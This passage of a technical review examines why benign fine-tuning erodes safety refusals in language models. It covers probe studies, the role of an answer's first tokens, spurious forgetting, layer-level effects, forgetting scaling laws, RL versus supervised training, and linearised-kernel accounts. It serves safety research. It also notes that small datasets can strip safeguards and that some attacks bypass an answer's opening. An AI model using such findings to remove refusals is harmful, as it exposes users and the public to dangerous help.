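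A larger problem is that a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. For example, the control probe detects long requests fairly well in the shared models, though presumably few refusals depend on length. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position. To show that a copy uses the surviving distinction, an experimenter would have to change the hidden state along the probe's direction and check whether the answer changed.

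Cao and colleagues also cite evidence that pretrained models separate harmful from harmless requests before any safety training. A model that had never learned to refuse might therefore pass the test at the end of the request. The result is good evidence that fine-tuned copies don't forget which requests are harmful, but it doesn't show that anything the developer added in safety training has survived.

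The correlation with compliance is also partly expected, because the probe readout just before the answer is closer to an inclination to refuse than to a judgement of harm. At that point, the shared models' probes flagged 97% to 99% of unfamiliar harmful requests, but also 47% to 83% of harmless requests written to look dangerous, which safety-trained models often refuse. A decline in the readout therefore partly measures the same loss of refusal, at an earlier stage of the computation. The readout can still rank copies of one model by how much refusal each has lost, without generating any answers, but it can't reliably compare different models. Copies of Qwen3-32B with clearly weakened refusal retained 57% to 76% of the readout, while some Gemma copies that had kept their refusal retained under 50%.

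### The first few words of an answer

The probe results point to the start of the answer, where Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training has most of its effect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested models that had not been fine-tuned further by inserting the chat template's assistant-opening tokens partway through a harmful answer. The harm was much easier to detect from the hidden states at those tokens than from the hidden states of the answer's own text.

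Qi and colleagues also suggest why harmless data would disturb an answer's opening. Chat training makes a model assign high probability to openings like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" when it replies to an ordinary request, but many fine-tuning datasets go straight to the answer. When the model gives the correct token a probability p, the training signal on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. The signal is therefore about ten times as large for an unexpected opening with p = 0.01 as for a later word with p = 0.9. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on dialogue summaries and database queries, they measured the largest gradients on the first few tokens. They suspect that the resulting large updates also affect the openings of refusals, because these occupy the same positions.

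The timing fits this view, since most of the rise in harmful compliance came in the first ten updates. With dialogue summaries, it rose from 1.5% to 22.1% after ten updates and to 25.5% after more than 600. With database queries, it was 13.6% after ten updates and 14.9% at the end. In a separate comparison, Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates instead of starting at the full rate. Harmful compliance then ended at 3.8% instead of 23.4% for summaries, and at 3.3% instead of 15.4% for database queries, with no loss of task performance.

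For these tasks, most of the damage came from a few large early updates that the model didn't need in order to learn. This supports the third view as much as this one. The result also isn't specific to the first tokens, because a gradual start makes the early updates smaller at every position in the answer. A gradual start doesn't always protect refusal. Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs also began with a short warm-up of about six updates, but fine-tuning on Alpaca still weakened refusal in all seven main models.

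A more specific test extends safety training further into the answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, alongside ordinary instructions that kept its other behaviour steady. After fine-tuning on summaries, this version complied with 2.1% of harmful requests, compared with 23.4% for the original model. After fine-tuning on database queries, the figures were 3.8% and 15.4%. Guo and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 on about 10,000 explicit refusals, yet both still complied with most harmful requests after benign fine-tuning. The models and fine-tuning data differ, so the contrast only suggests that how far safety training reaches into the answer matters more than the amount of training.

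Shallow safety training may also be avoidable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, averaged over three models. The paper uses this to explain why the models resist attacks that bypass the opening of an answer, which is a different property from staying safe after benign fine-tuning.

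### Knowledge that fine-tuning hides

Research on forgetting had already distinguished losing an ability from ceasing to use it. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) treats forgetting as a change in how a model infers which task it faces. According to the description of that work in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), a different prompt can restore abilities that a fine-tuned model seems to have lost. If the same is true of refusal, a copy trained on Alpaca would treat every request, including one about burglary, as a request for a helpful answer.

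In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) say that such a model has lost "task alignment", the ability to apply its knowledge to a particular task. To test this, they trained a new model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 updates, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

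Zheng and colleagues tested whether a model that quickly recovers facts after a little retraining had kept them or simply learned them again. They retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the untrained half returned to about 96%, even when this retraining came at the end of training on the new people. The model must have kept those facts, because it could not have worked out one person's birthday from other people's birthdays.

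The same argument doesn't work for refusal. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a small dataset designed to weaken its safeguards, and the model's rate of safe answers on AdvBench fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten examples of refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. Guo and colleagues got a similar recovery with ten examples after benign training. Unlike a birthday, a refusal is easy to guess, and either model may simply have learned to decline everything. A fair equivalent of the biography test would include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to get into one's own house without a key. If the model answered those and refused the harmful ones, quick relearning would be a much less plausible explanation.

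Palit and colleagues avoid the problem altogether, because they recover lost facts without any old examples. They first explain the loss with a small mathematical model in which each fact has a key, and any two keys overlap by about α. Training on new facts then moves the hidden state h of every old fact at roughly the same rate:

dh/dt ≈ −α × (average gradient of the new facts' loss with respect to their hidden states).

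If the new answers are all of one type, these gradients point in the same direction. The old facts then shift together toward the new answers, and the model stops giving the old answers. But the old facts keep their positions relative to one another, so undoing the shift should restore the old answers.

To test this in a real language model, OLMo 2 1B, Palit and colleagues compared the weights before and after training on new facts. They then removed only the strongest direction of the change in each weight matrix. Most of the old facts became accessible again, whereas removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Relearning can't explain this recovery, since the edit contains no information about the old facts. The edit did not repair a slower loss of individual facts. Applying the same edit to a copy of the model that had lost its refusals would be a good test of the fourth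 view.

The mechanism may not apply to refusal. A shift common to all requests should lower the probe scores of both harmful and harmless requests, but Cao and colleagues found that only the scores of harmful requests changed. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes a different link, arguing that task alignment, like refusal, depends largely on the first few tokens of an answer. If so, lost refusals and lost question-answering would both come from the same kind of disturbance at the start of an answer.

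### Where in the network the change sits

Researchers who think the knowledge survives disagree about which layers stop using it. Zheng and colleagues point to the bottom layers, where processing begins. In the biography experiment, freezing the bottom seven layers while training on the new people left accuracy on the original people at 44% instead of 11%. In the safety experiment, freezing the bottom six layers kept compliance with harmful requests at about 1%, compared with nearly 100% without freezing. However, freezing early layers also changes what later layers can learn, so these results don't show that refusal depends on the bottom layers in particular.

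Guo and colleagues place the cause in the final layer, based on curvature measurements and activation patching. They examined hidden states at the last token before the answer, the same token where Cao and colleagues found the loss of separation. The two groups agree that a weakened refusal signal survives at that token. But Cao and colleagues could tell copies with weakened refusal from the others at earlier layers, starting between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, depending on the model. In five of the eight models the difference was visible by the halfway point, and it was greatest in the last third of the layers.

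The LoRA copies give another reason to doubt that the final layer is the only cause. Cao and colleagues trained only the attention matrices, which move information from one token to another. They left the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately, unchanged from the shared model. These include the final-layer matrix in which Guo and colleagues found the sharpest rise in curvature. Refusal still weakened in 66 of the 120 LoRA copies, so it can weaken without any change to that matrix. The matrix's curvature may still have risen, because curvature also depends on the rest of the network. The outputs of the feed-forward blocks lost more separation than those of the attention blocks, even though only the attention weights had changed. Presumably the feed-forward blocks were receiving altered inputs.

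A plausible explanation is that the copy registers the harm at the end of the request, but less of this information reaches the token where the answer begins. Attention would have to carry it there, and the loss first appears in the middle layers. Guo and colleagues' patching results suggest that this explanation is incomplete, at least in the Llama copy they examined. The effect of their patches kept growing with depth, so the later layers must have weakened refusal further. A loss that begins in the middle of the network and builds up toward the output fits the two sets of results better than a fault in any single layer.

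## Do other abilities fade in the same way?

Fine-tuning also weakens abilities unrelated to safety. On the first view, refusals fade by the same rules as those abilities, so a user who trains gently should keep both, and general test scores should give some warning when refusals are lost. On the second view, refusals can disappear while those scores still look normal. The evidence falls between these views. Long training and high learning rates tend to damage both refusals and other abilities. But fine-tuning harms performance on multiple-choice questions much less than on questions where the model has to write out its answer, and researchers have mostly compared refusal with multiple-choice tests.

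### Early measurements

Luo and colleagues (2023) trained a range of language models on instructions and found losses in knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, with the largest in knowledge. Larger models lost more than smaller ones. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, quotes one of their results, a fall in accuracy from 36.18% to 26.06% on the social-science questions in MMLU. Guessing scores 25%, so the model started only about 11 points above chance and lost about 10 of them.

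*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training copies of a model on programming or mathematics, using either instructions with answers or up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. Each copy was then scored on abilities the model already had, with higher scores meaning less forgetting. After training on programming instructions, the score was 0.414 with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64. After training on mathematical text, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.613 and 0.616, with LoRA at rank 256. Instruction data caused more forgetting than raw text, and longer training generally made it worse.

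LoRA also learned less, but that doesn't seem to be the only reason it forgot less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared copies that fitted the new task equally well, and LoRA still forgot less. At large learning rates, though, some LoRA copies forgot more than fully fine-tuned ones. Refusals similarly survived LoRA better than full fine-tuning in the experiments by Guo and colleagues, but LoRA at a high learning rate can still weaken them.

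### How forgetting grows with training

Kalajdzievski looked for a formula to predict how much a model forgets during fine-tuning. He fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat with LoRA at six ranks from 8 to 256, for 260 updates of 32 passages each. The new data were either OpenOrca or 100 news articles that appeared after the model's training. To measure forgetting, he calculated each copy's loss on encyclopaedia text, using the token that the original model rated most likely to come next as the correct answer. Even the original model has a loss above zero, because it never gives that token a probability of 100%, so only differences between copies are informative.

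As the copies learned the new data, forgetting rose in a nearly straight line:

forgetting = 2.05 − 1.73 × (fine-tuning loss) for OpenOrca,

forgetting = 3.13 − 1.06 × (fine-tuning loss) for news.

Each 0.1 drop in fine-tuning loss came with 0.17 more forgetting on OpenOrca and 0.11 more on news. The fitted lines explain 94.5% of the variance for OpenOrca and 97.4% for news. Kalajdzievski concluded that a user who wants a given level of performance can't avoid the forgetting by stopping early or training fewer weights.

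That conclusion was too strong. When he tried other methods on OpenOrca, such as full fine-tuning or training only the top three layers, the line explained just 18.5% of the variance. A formula based on the number of trainable weights P and the number of updates U held up better, at 87%. With his constants for OpenOrca, it is

forgetting = 0.986 − 0.00347 × [(388,000/P)^0.0351 + (23.6/U)^0.1468]^7.69.

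At rank 8, or about 20 million trainable weights, this gives 0.77 after 75 updates and 0.87 after 260. At rank 256, with 32 times as many weights, the figures are 0.85 and 0.92. So in this range, making three and a half times as many updates can cause more forgetting than training 32 times as many weights. The heating firm would also make 75 updates, but it would go over the same 300 replies five times, whereas every example in Kalajdzievski's runs was new.

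Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, varied the size of the model itself. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights and fully fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, using 300,000 to 30 million tokens of each. They evaluated each copy at the point where it best predicted unseen text of the new kind, and measured how much its loss on pretraining text had risen. Their formula is

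rise in loss = A × D^β / ((1 + Bf) × M)^α + E,

where D is the number of new tokens, M is the number of weights in the model and f is the share of pretraining text mixed into the new data. The other letters are constants that depend on the kind of text. The formula predicts the loss on pretraining text with an average error of about half a percent.

In this formula, larger models forget less, whereas Luo and colleagues found that they forget more. Bethune and colleagues suggest that a larger model has room for a new task alongside its old knowledge. Kalajdzievski attributes the opposite result to larger models fitting the new data better, and so moving further from where they started. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) found no consistent effect of size in seven chat models with 4 to 80 billion weights, so a user can't count on a bigger model to forget less.

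### A prediction for 300 replies

The closest match to the heating firm's data among the 12 kinds of text is a collection of company emails, for which A = 51, B = 1,560, α = 0.46, β = 0.19 and E = 0.05. At 100 tokens a reply, the firm has 30,000 tokens. For the 1.27-billion-weight model,

51 × 30,000^0.19 / (1.27 × 10⁹)^0.46 + 0.05 = 0.023 + 0.05 = 0.073.

A rise of 0.073 means the copy gives each token of the old text about 7% less probability, on average. If pretraining text made up 1% of the training mix, 1 + Bf would be 16.6, the first term would shrink to 0.006, and the total would fall to 0.056. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

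| Model size (weights) | New data (tokens) | Rise in loss, new data only | Rise in loss, 1% pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 300,000 | 0.226 | 0.098 |
| 1.27 billion | 30,000 | 0.073 | 0.056 |
| 1.27 billion | 300,000 | 0.086 | 0.060 |
| 1.27 billion | 30 million | 0.137 | 0.074 |

The firm's row is an extrapolation, since its dataset is a tenth the size of the smallest that Bethune and colleagues tried. Most of the predicted rise in that row is the constant E. They attribute E to the learning rate, which is higher in fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining and so undoes some of the benefit of ending pretraining at a low rate. In the formula, replay (mixing in pretraining text) reduces only the part of the rise that depends on the new data, not E. By their constants, 1% of pretraining text removes about half of that part when the new data are Wikipedia articles and 96%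 when they are math problems.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data also greatly reduces forgetting in instruction-tuned models, and allows a high learning rate without much loss. Few users have the original pretraining text, but a language model can generate a rough substitute. Rehearsal also protects individual facts. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model that already knew the identifiers of some biological terms was 90% less likely to lose one if it was in the fine-tuning data than if it was not. How often a term appeared in the pretraining corpus made no significant difference. This is some evidence against the idea that behaviour learned from little data is the most fragile, though findings about biology facts may not apply to refusals.

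The firm can't use any of these formulas to predict whether its copy will still refuse. Suppose that one token in 100,000 of the old text is the start of a reply to a harmful request, and that fine-tuning cuts the probability of refusing there from 0.95 to 0.45, enough to turn a refusal into compliance. The divergence at that token is 0.59, so if the shared model's probabilities were accurate before fine-tuning, the average loss would rise by about 0.000006. The rise predicted for the firm's copy is about twelve thousand times larger, so no one monitoring the average would notice the lost refusals. For the same reason, replaying ordinary web text might hold the average steady without protecting refusals.

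### Learning from the model's own answers

The copies described so far learned from answers or text that someone else supplied, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *RL's Razor* compares the two methods using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, science questions and software tool use. The researchers trained dozens of copies with different settings to compare forgetting at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on six general tests almost unchanged. Supervised copies forgot more as they improved on the new task, most sharply when that task was math.

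The best predictor of forgetting was KL(shared‖copy), the divergence between the shared model and the copy, averaged over prompts from the new task. The researchers compared it with other predictors using a small network that classified pictures of digits and clothing, which they retrained on the digits alone. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variance in how much the network forgot about clothing. Three measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%, including one that used Fisher information to give more weight to the sensitive directions. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%. This supports the first view if "close to the shared model" means having similar answers, but much less if it means having similar weights.

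An invented example illustrates why reinforcement learning stays closer. A customer asks the heating firm for a visit on Saturday, and the shared model has three possible replies: a wrong one (60%), a correct one in plain wording (30%) and a correct one in the firm's wording (10%). If any correct reply earns the reward, training removes the wrong one and keeps the other two in their old proportions, 75% to 25%. The divergence KL(copy‖shared) is then

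0.75 log(0.75/0.30) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.10) = 0.92.

Supervised training on the staff's replies moves all the probability to the firm's wording, and the divergence is log(1/0.10) = 2.30. *RL's Razor* proves that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning ends at whichever fully correct solution has the smallest divergence of this kind. (The proof uses KL(copy‖shared), while the best predictor was KL(shared‖copy), but in the small network both predicted forgetting well.)

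The advantage depends on how much freedom the task leaves. If the firm rewarded only its own wording, reinforcement learning would also end at 2.30. The firm wants its copy to learn its house style, so it might gain little by switching methods. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a related case in a simple linear classifier. Even when every training answer is correct, fitting the answers' style can shift the classifier's boundary between right and wrong answers and disrupt what it learned earlier.

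The content of the answers seems to matter more than the algorithm. *RL's Razor* reports that the small network forgot even less with supervised training than with reinforcement learning when the supervised labels were the correct ones that required the least divergence. This fits the earlier finding that models lose much less safety when they train on their own answers to Dolly and Alpaca questions.

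*Retaining by Doing* found the same difference between the two methods in larger models. Supervised training on MMLU questions raised the MMLU score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no average loss on the other tasks. Training on answers that the model had written before fine-tuning began still caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each epoch largely prevented it.

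The same experiments include exceptions to the rule about divergence. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles produced a divergence of 70.6 and no forgetting. Supervised training on the model's own answers to MMLU questions produced a smaller divergence, 39.3, but a loss of 34.6 points. A divergence that was harmless on one task may therefore not be safe on another.

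Reinforcement learning doesn't always protect old abilities either. *CFA* (2026) tested this by training Qwen3-VL models, which handle images and text, without any penalty for moving away from the original model. The four-billion-weight model reached 93.4% accuracy on a navigation task, and its largest drop on any other test was 1% to 2%. Training the same model on medical questions or puzzles caused drops of 25% to 39% on the worst-affected test.

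### Gentler settings

Much of the reported difference between the two methods comes from the learning rate. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated the MMLU experiment from *Retaining by Doing*, first at the learning rate in its released code and then at a lower one with smaller batches.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU | Change on MMLU (points) | Average change on five other tasks (points) |
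|---|---|---|
| Supervised, rate 5 × 10⁻⁵, batches of 128 | +9.34 | −33.00 |
| Supervised, rate 10⁻⁵, batches of 16 | +12.13 | +0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | +11.95 | −1.22 |

The gentler supervised run learned more and, on average, forgot nothing. Both supervised runs lasted two epochs, but the gentler one made eight times as many updates. How much a copy forgets therefore doesn't follow from the number of updates or from how well it learns its task. Kalajdzievski's formulas might suggest otherwise, but they describe what happens as training continues under one recipe.

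*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) also reduces forgetting, by adjusting the learning rate according to the loss. Across six combinations of model and task, this cut the total drop on general tests from 61.9 points to 3.9, while accuracy on the new tasks stayed competitive with ordinary fine-tuning. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), however, reports an average drop of 33.2 points in general abilities after supervised training.

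Some tasks do force a choice between learning the task and keeping other abilities. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,501 questions from the American bar exam, with explanations. The copy with the best combined score for learning and retention gained 23.3 points on the exam and lost an average of 9.9 elsewhere. Among copies that lost at most two points on average elsewhere, the best gained only 7.3 on the exam. With a limit of three points, ordinary supervised training still gained only 7.3. Another method trains the model on its own answers, guided by a version of itself that has seen the correct one, and it gained 18.5 points within the same limit.

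The researchers also looked for a warning sign that a user could monitor during training. Neither the distance the weights had moved nor the loss on the new task distinguished the runs with catastrophic forgetting from the others. The user therefore has to test the old abilities directly, but a few tests may be enough. Scores on most of the nine old abilities rose and fell together across settings, and choosing settings by just three tests (MMLU, math and refusal of harmful prompts) gave the same result as using all nine.

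### Refusals and other abilities in the same copies

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats safety training as an earlier task that a model forgets like any other. Testing that idea requires measuring safety and other abilities in the same fine-tuned copies. *RL's Razor* has no refusal test, and *Retaining by Doing* averages its two safety tests with other tasks. That average barely changed when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on MMLU with reinforcement learning. A large loss of safety is unlikely in that case, since gains on the other tests would have had to offset it.

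Joshi and colleagues report each score separately. The table compares the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the supervised copies that had the best combined score for learning and retention. The last two rows are the safety tests, and higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | Original | Science (2,674 examples) | Tool use (4,046) | Bar exam (1,501) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 71.8 | 71.5 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
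| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 73.3 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 50.4 |
| Math (MATH) | 72.3 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 52.9 |
| Programming | 60.1 | 65.9 | 58.5 | 45.4 |
| Refusing harmful prompts (WildGuardTest) | 77.2 | 75.1 | 73.8 | 65.2 |
| Resisting attempts to get round refusals (WildJailbreak) | 21.5 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 10.7 |

A firm that tested its bar-exam copy only on MMLU would think nothing had changed. Both safety scores fell in all three copies, as the second view predicts, but so did instruction-following and math. The bar-exam copy lost more points on instructions (23) and math (19) than on the two safety tests (12 and 11), but its largest proportional loss was on WildJailbreak, where its score halved. Which ability faded most therefore depends on whether one counts points or proportions, and on which safety test one uses.

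The results divide more clearly between tests in which the model writes an answer and tests in which it chooses among fixed options. At the highest learning rate Joshi and colleagues tried, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on average on the written tests, which included both safety tests, and by 3 to 8 on the fixed-option tests. The main evidence for the second view comes from Guo and colleagues, who found that refusal fell much further than knowledge after 100 examples. But MMLU and their other two general tests all used fixed options, so part of that gap may come from the format of the tests. Showing that refusal is lost before other abilities would also require testing written math or instruction-following in the same copies.

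A model's score on a multiple-choice test can also change little even when many of its answers change. After 200 updates on OpenOrca, Kalajdzievski's copy of Llama 2 scored 52.0% on hard science questions, compared with 54.1% for the original. Yet it gave the same answer as the original on only 67.2% of them, and new correct answers made up for most of the new mistakes.

Kalajdzievski gave 50 harmful requests to the original model and to two copies trained at rank 8. The original refused 32, the copy trained on news refused 24 and the copy trained on OpenOrca refused 16. Neither copy refused anything the original had accepted, so no new refusals offset the losses. (The prompts he prints are harder than plain AdvBench requests, which probably explains why the original refused so few.) The OpenOrca copy kept 96% of the original's accuracy on science questions but only half of its refusals.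 If we instead count how many of the original's responses survived, the figures are 67% for science questions and 50% for refusals. Fifty requests are too few for a precise comparison, but much of the apparent fragility of refusal seems to come from measuring it more strictly than other abilities.

Other habits also change while knowledge scores hold steady. Thede and colleagues trained Qwen 3 Next, with 80 billion weights, on a mixture of legal and general data. Its scores changed by less than 1% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on instruction-following, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. Across all seven models, they found the largest changes in robustness, such as coping with other languages or rephrased questions, and in default behaviour, such as how much the model writes. Their datasets had 60,000 or more examples, so the size of these changes may not apply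 to a small firm.

Models with no safety training can also lose behaviours quickly when fine-tuned. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes transformers trained on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned on sequences that never used some of its rules. Fine-tuning quickly suppressed the behaviour that depended on the missing rules, but the internal information about those rules deteriorated only after much longer training. This resembles what happens to refusals according to the fourth view, which suggests that the pattern isn't specific to safety.

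Which abilities fade first also depends on the new data. Training on news articles substantially damaged the Llama copy's performance on science questions but left three-quarters of its refusals intact. Training on OpenOrca did little harm to its science score but removed half of its refusals. Kalajdzievski attributes this to OpenOrca's many examples of reasoning and following instructions, which news articles lack. The heating firm's replies are more like OpenOrca in this respect, because in every one the staff do what the customer asked.

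## Does the linear account hold for deep networks?

The regression examples behind the first view have exact solutions because the output is linear in the weights, so doubling a change in the weights doubles its effect. In a language model, each layer takes the previous layer's output as input, so the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. Any smooth network still behaves like a linear model if its weights change little enough. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary fine-tuning keeps the changes that small, and whether refusals would survive even if it did.

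### Gradients in place of inputs

Let f(x; θ) be one number that a model with weights θ computes for a prompt x. For a burglary request, a useful choice is the log-odds of refusing, log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability that the answer begins with a refusal. Near the shared weights θ₀,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The right-hand side is the linearised model. It can still depend on the prompt in complicated ways, but it is linear in the weights. The regression results therefore apply to it, with the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) in place of the input x.

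Suppose the copy now trains on one example z, and χ is the rate at which the loss changes with the output on z. Gradient descent moves the weights by −ηχ∇f(z; θ₀), which changes the output for any other prompt x by

−ηχK(x, z), where K(x, z) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(z; θ₀).

K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how far learning from one prompt carries over to another. If K is zero between every boiler enquiry and every burglary request, training on the enquiries doesn't change how often the model refuses the requests. If K isn't zero, small effects can add up. For example, 75 updates that each lower the log-odds of refusing by 0.042 would be enough to reduce the probability of refusing from 0.95 to 0.45, a drop of about 3.1 in the log-odds.

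A developer can calculate K from the shared model before anyone fine-tunes it, so if the linearised model were accurate, K would predict which datasets weaken refusals. Guo and colleagues' results cast doubt on this, at least for harsh training settings, because choosing the examples whose gradients conflicted least with refusal did not stop refusals from weakening.

### When training is lazy

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the kernel to study networks that start from random weights. As the layers become infinitely wide, K stays constant throughout training, and the network learns exactly as a linear model would. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that great width isn't essential. They call training "lazy" when the real model and its linearised version follow nearly the same path until training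 stops. For squared error, this happens when

κ = (starting error) × (size of the second derivative) ÷ (size of the first derivative)²

is much smaller than 1, with both derivatives taken with respect to the weights.

The simplest nonlinear example is a model whose output is the product of two weights, uv. At u = v = 1 the output is 1. If the target is 3, κ is 1, and the linearised model predicts that weights of (2, 2) will fit it, but those weights give 4. If the target is 1.1, κ is 0.05, and the predicted weights of (1.05, 1.05) give 1.1025. Larger starting weights also make the linear approximation more accurate. At u = v = 10 the output is 100, and a target of 102 gives the same starting error of 2 as in the first case, but κ is only 0.01.

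Chizat and colleagues also bound the gap between the two models' outputs, as a share of the starting error. The bound is roughly κ times the square of the number of full-sized steps (about the largest that keep gradient descent stable). With κ = 0.01, the bound equals the starting error after ten such steps, and beyond that it guarantees very little. Under stronger assumptions, they prove a bound that doesn't grow with time.

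In experiments, image-recognition networks did worse when forced into lazy training, so lazy training probably doesn't explain the success of deep learning in general. But those networks were trained from scratch. Fine-tuning starts with a network that can already do much of the task, so the starting error is smaller.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether this is enough for language models. They say fine-tuning shows "kernel behaviour" when each update changes the output about as much as the gradient predicts and the gradient stays about the same as before training. They took models that fill in missing words and fine-tuned them on 14 language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. With a suitable prompt, such as "This is [blank]" to be filled with "great" or "terrible", the task resembles pretraining and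 the starting error is small. These runs often showed kernel behaviour, but the kernel performed well only when the prompt was meaningful.

The linear account is less likely to hold for the heating firm's task. The firm's replies are whole paragraphs in a style that the shared model doesn't use, so the starting error is larger than for a one-word answer. Malladi and colleagues tested performance on the new tasks, so their results don't show whether the linearised model would predict changes in refusals.

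Most users train with Adam, which weakens the link to regression further. Early in training, at a low learning rate, Adam moves every weight by about the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. The kernel then becomes ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(z)). In the earlier two-weight regression model, suppose the shared weights start at (1, 1), safety equals the second weight, and the only training example has input (1, 0.01) and target 3. Gradient descent moves safety from 1 to 1.02. If both weights move equally instead, the model fits the example at (2.97, 2.97), so safety nearly triples.

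So with Adam, a small overlap between the data and refusal does not always have a small effect. Adam can also move the weights at right angles to every training gradient, which undermines the argument that training on 300 replies can change them in only a few of eight billion directions. In a real batch, small gradients from different training examples often have opposite signs and partly cancel, so the distortion should be milder than in the earlier example. Malladi and colleagues also cite a result that no kernel describes later training with Adam when batches are large.

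### A penalty that keeps the copy close

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, don't assume that the copy stays near the shared model. They make it stay there, by adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to a squared-error loss. Their bounds depend on the starting error e₀ on the training data, the steepest slope s of the outputs as the weights change, and the fastest rate c at which that slope can itself change. After training time t (the learning rate times the number of updates),

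‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ 2se₀(1 − e^(−λt))/λ.

The distance therefore cannot exceed 2se₀/λ, however long training lasts. With s = e₀ = 1 and λ = 100, this limit is 0.02, while the more general bound in the first view gives 0.14.

They then bound the gap between the outputs of the penalised copy and those of a linearised model:

gap ≤ 2s²e₀(4ce₀/λ + 1)(t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ).

A stronger penalty shrinks the curvature term in the bound, 4ce₀/λ, but not the 1 beside it, because the linearised model in the proof has no penalty. As λ grows, the real copy stops moving while the linearised model goes on learning the task, so the two can't converge. For a strong penalty the bound is about 2s²e₀t. Neither model's training error rises during training, so their outputs can never differ by more than 2e₀. The bound therefore adds information only while t is below about 1/s², which is roughly the time the model takes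 to learn whatever it learns fastest.

The experiments used LoRA to fine-tune RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights, on two tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical and judging whether a film review is positive. The training switched the penalty off whenever it would have worked against the new task. In the table, distance is how far the weights moved during training, and gap is how much the fine-tuned model's output differs from the linearised model's.

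| λ | Grammar: distance | Grammar: gap | Grammar: accuracy | Reviews: distance | Reviews: gap | Reviews: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |

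A penalty of 10 cut the distance by 64% for grammar and 87% for reviews with almost no loss of accuracy, which gives the first view some support. The evidence on linearity is much weaker. The same penalty narrowed the gap by only 24% for grammar and 17% for reviews, and weaker penalties widened it on reviews. The KL divergence between the copy's predictions and the linearised model's was between 0.32 and 0.58 on reviews. For comparison, a drop in refusal probability from 0.95 to 0.55 gives a divergence of 0.41. A linearised model this inaccurate couldn't reliably predict which refusals a copy would keep.

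The theory also covers only squared error and plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments, like most fine-tuning, used a loss based on probabilities and a version of Adam. It applies only to training with the penalty. It requires the outputs to change smoothly as the weights change, but Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested smoothness across different inputs, which is a different property.

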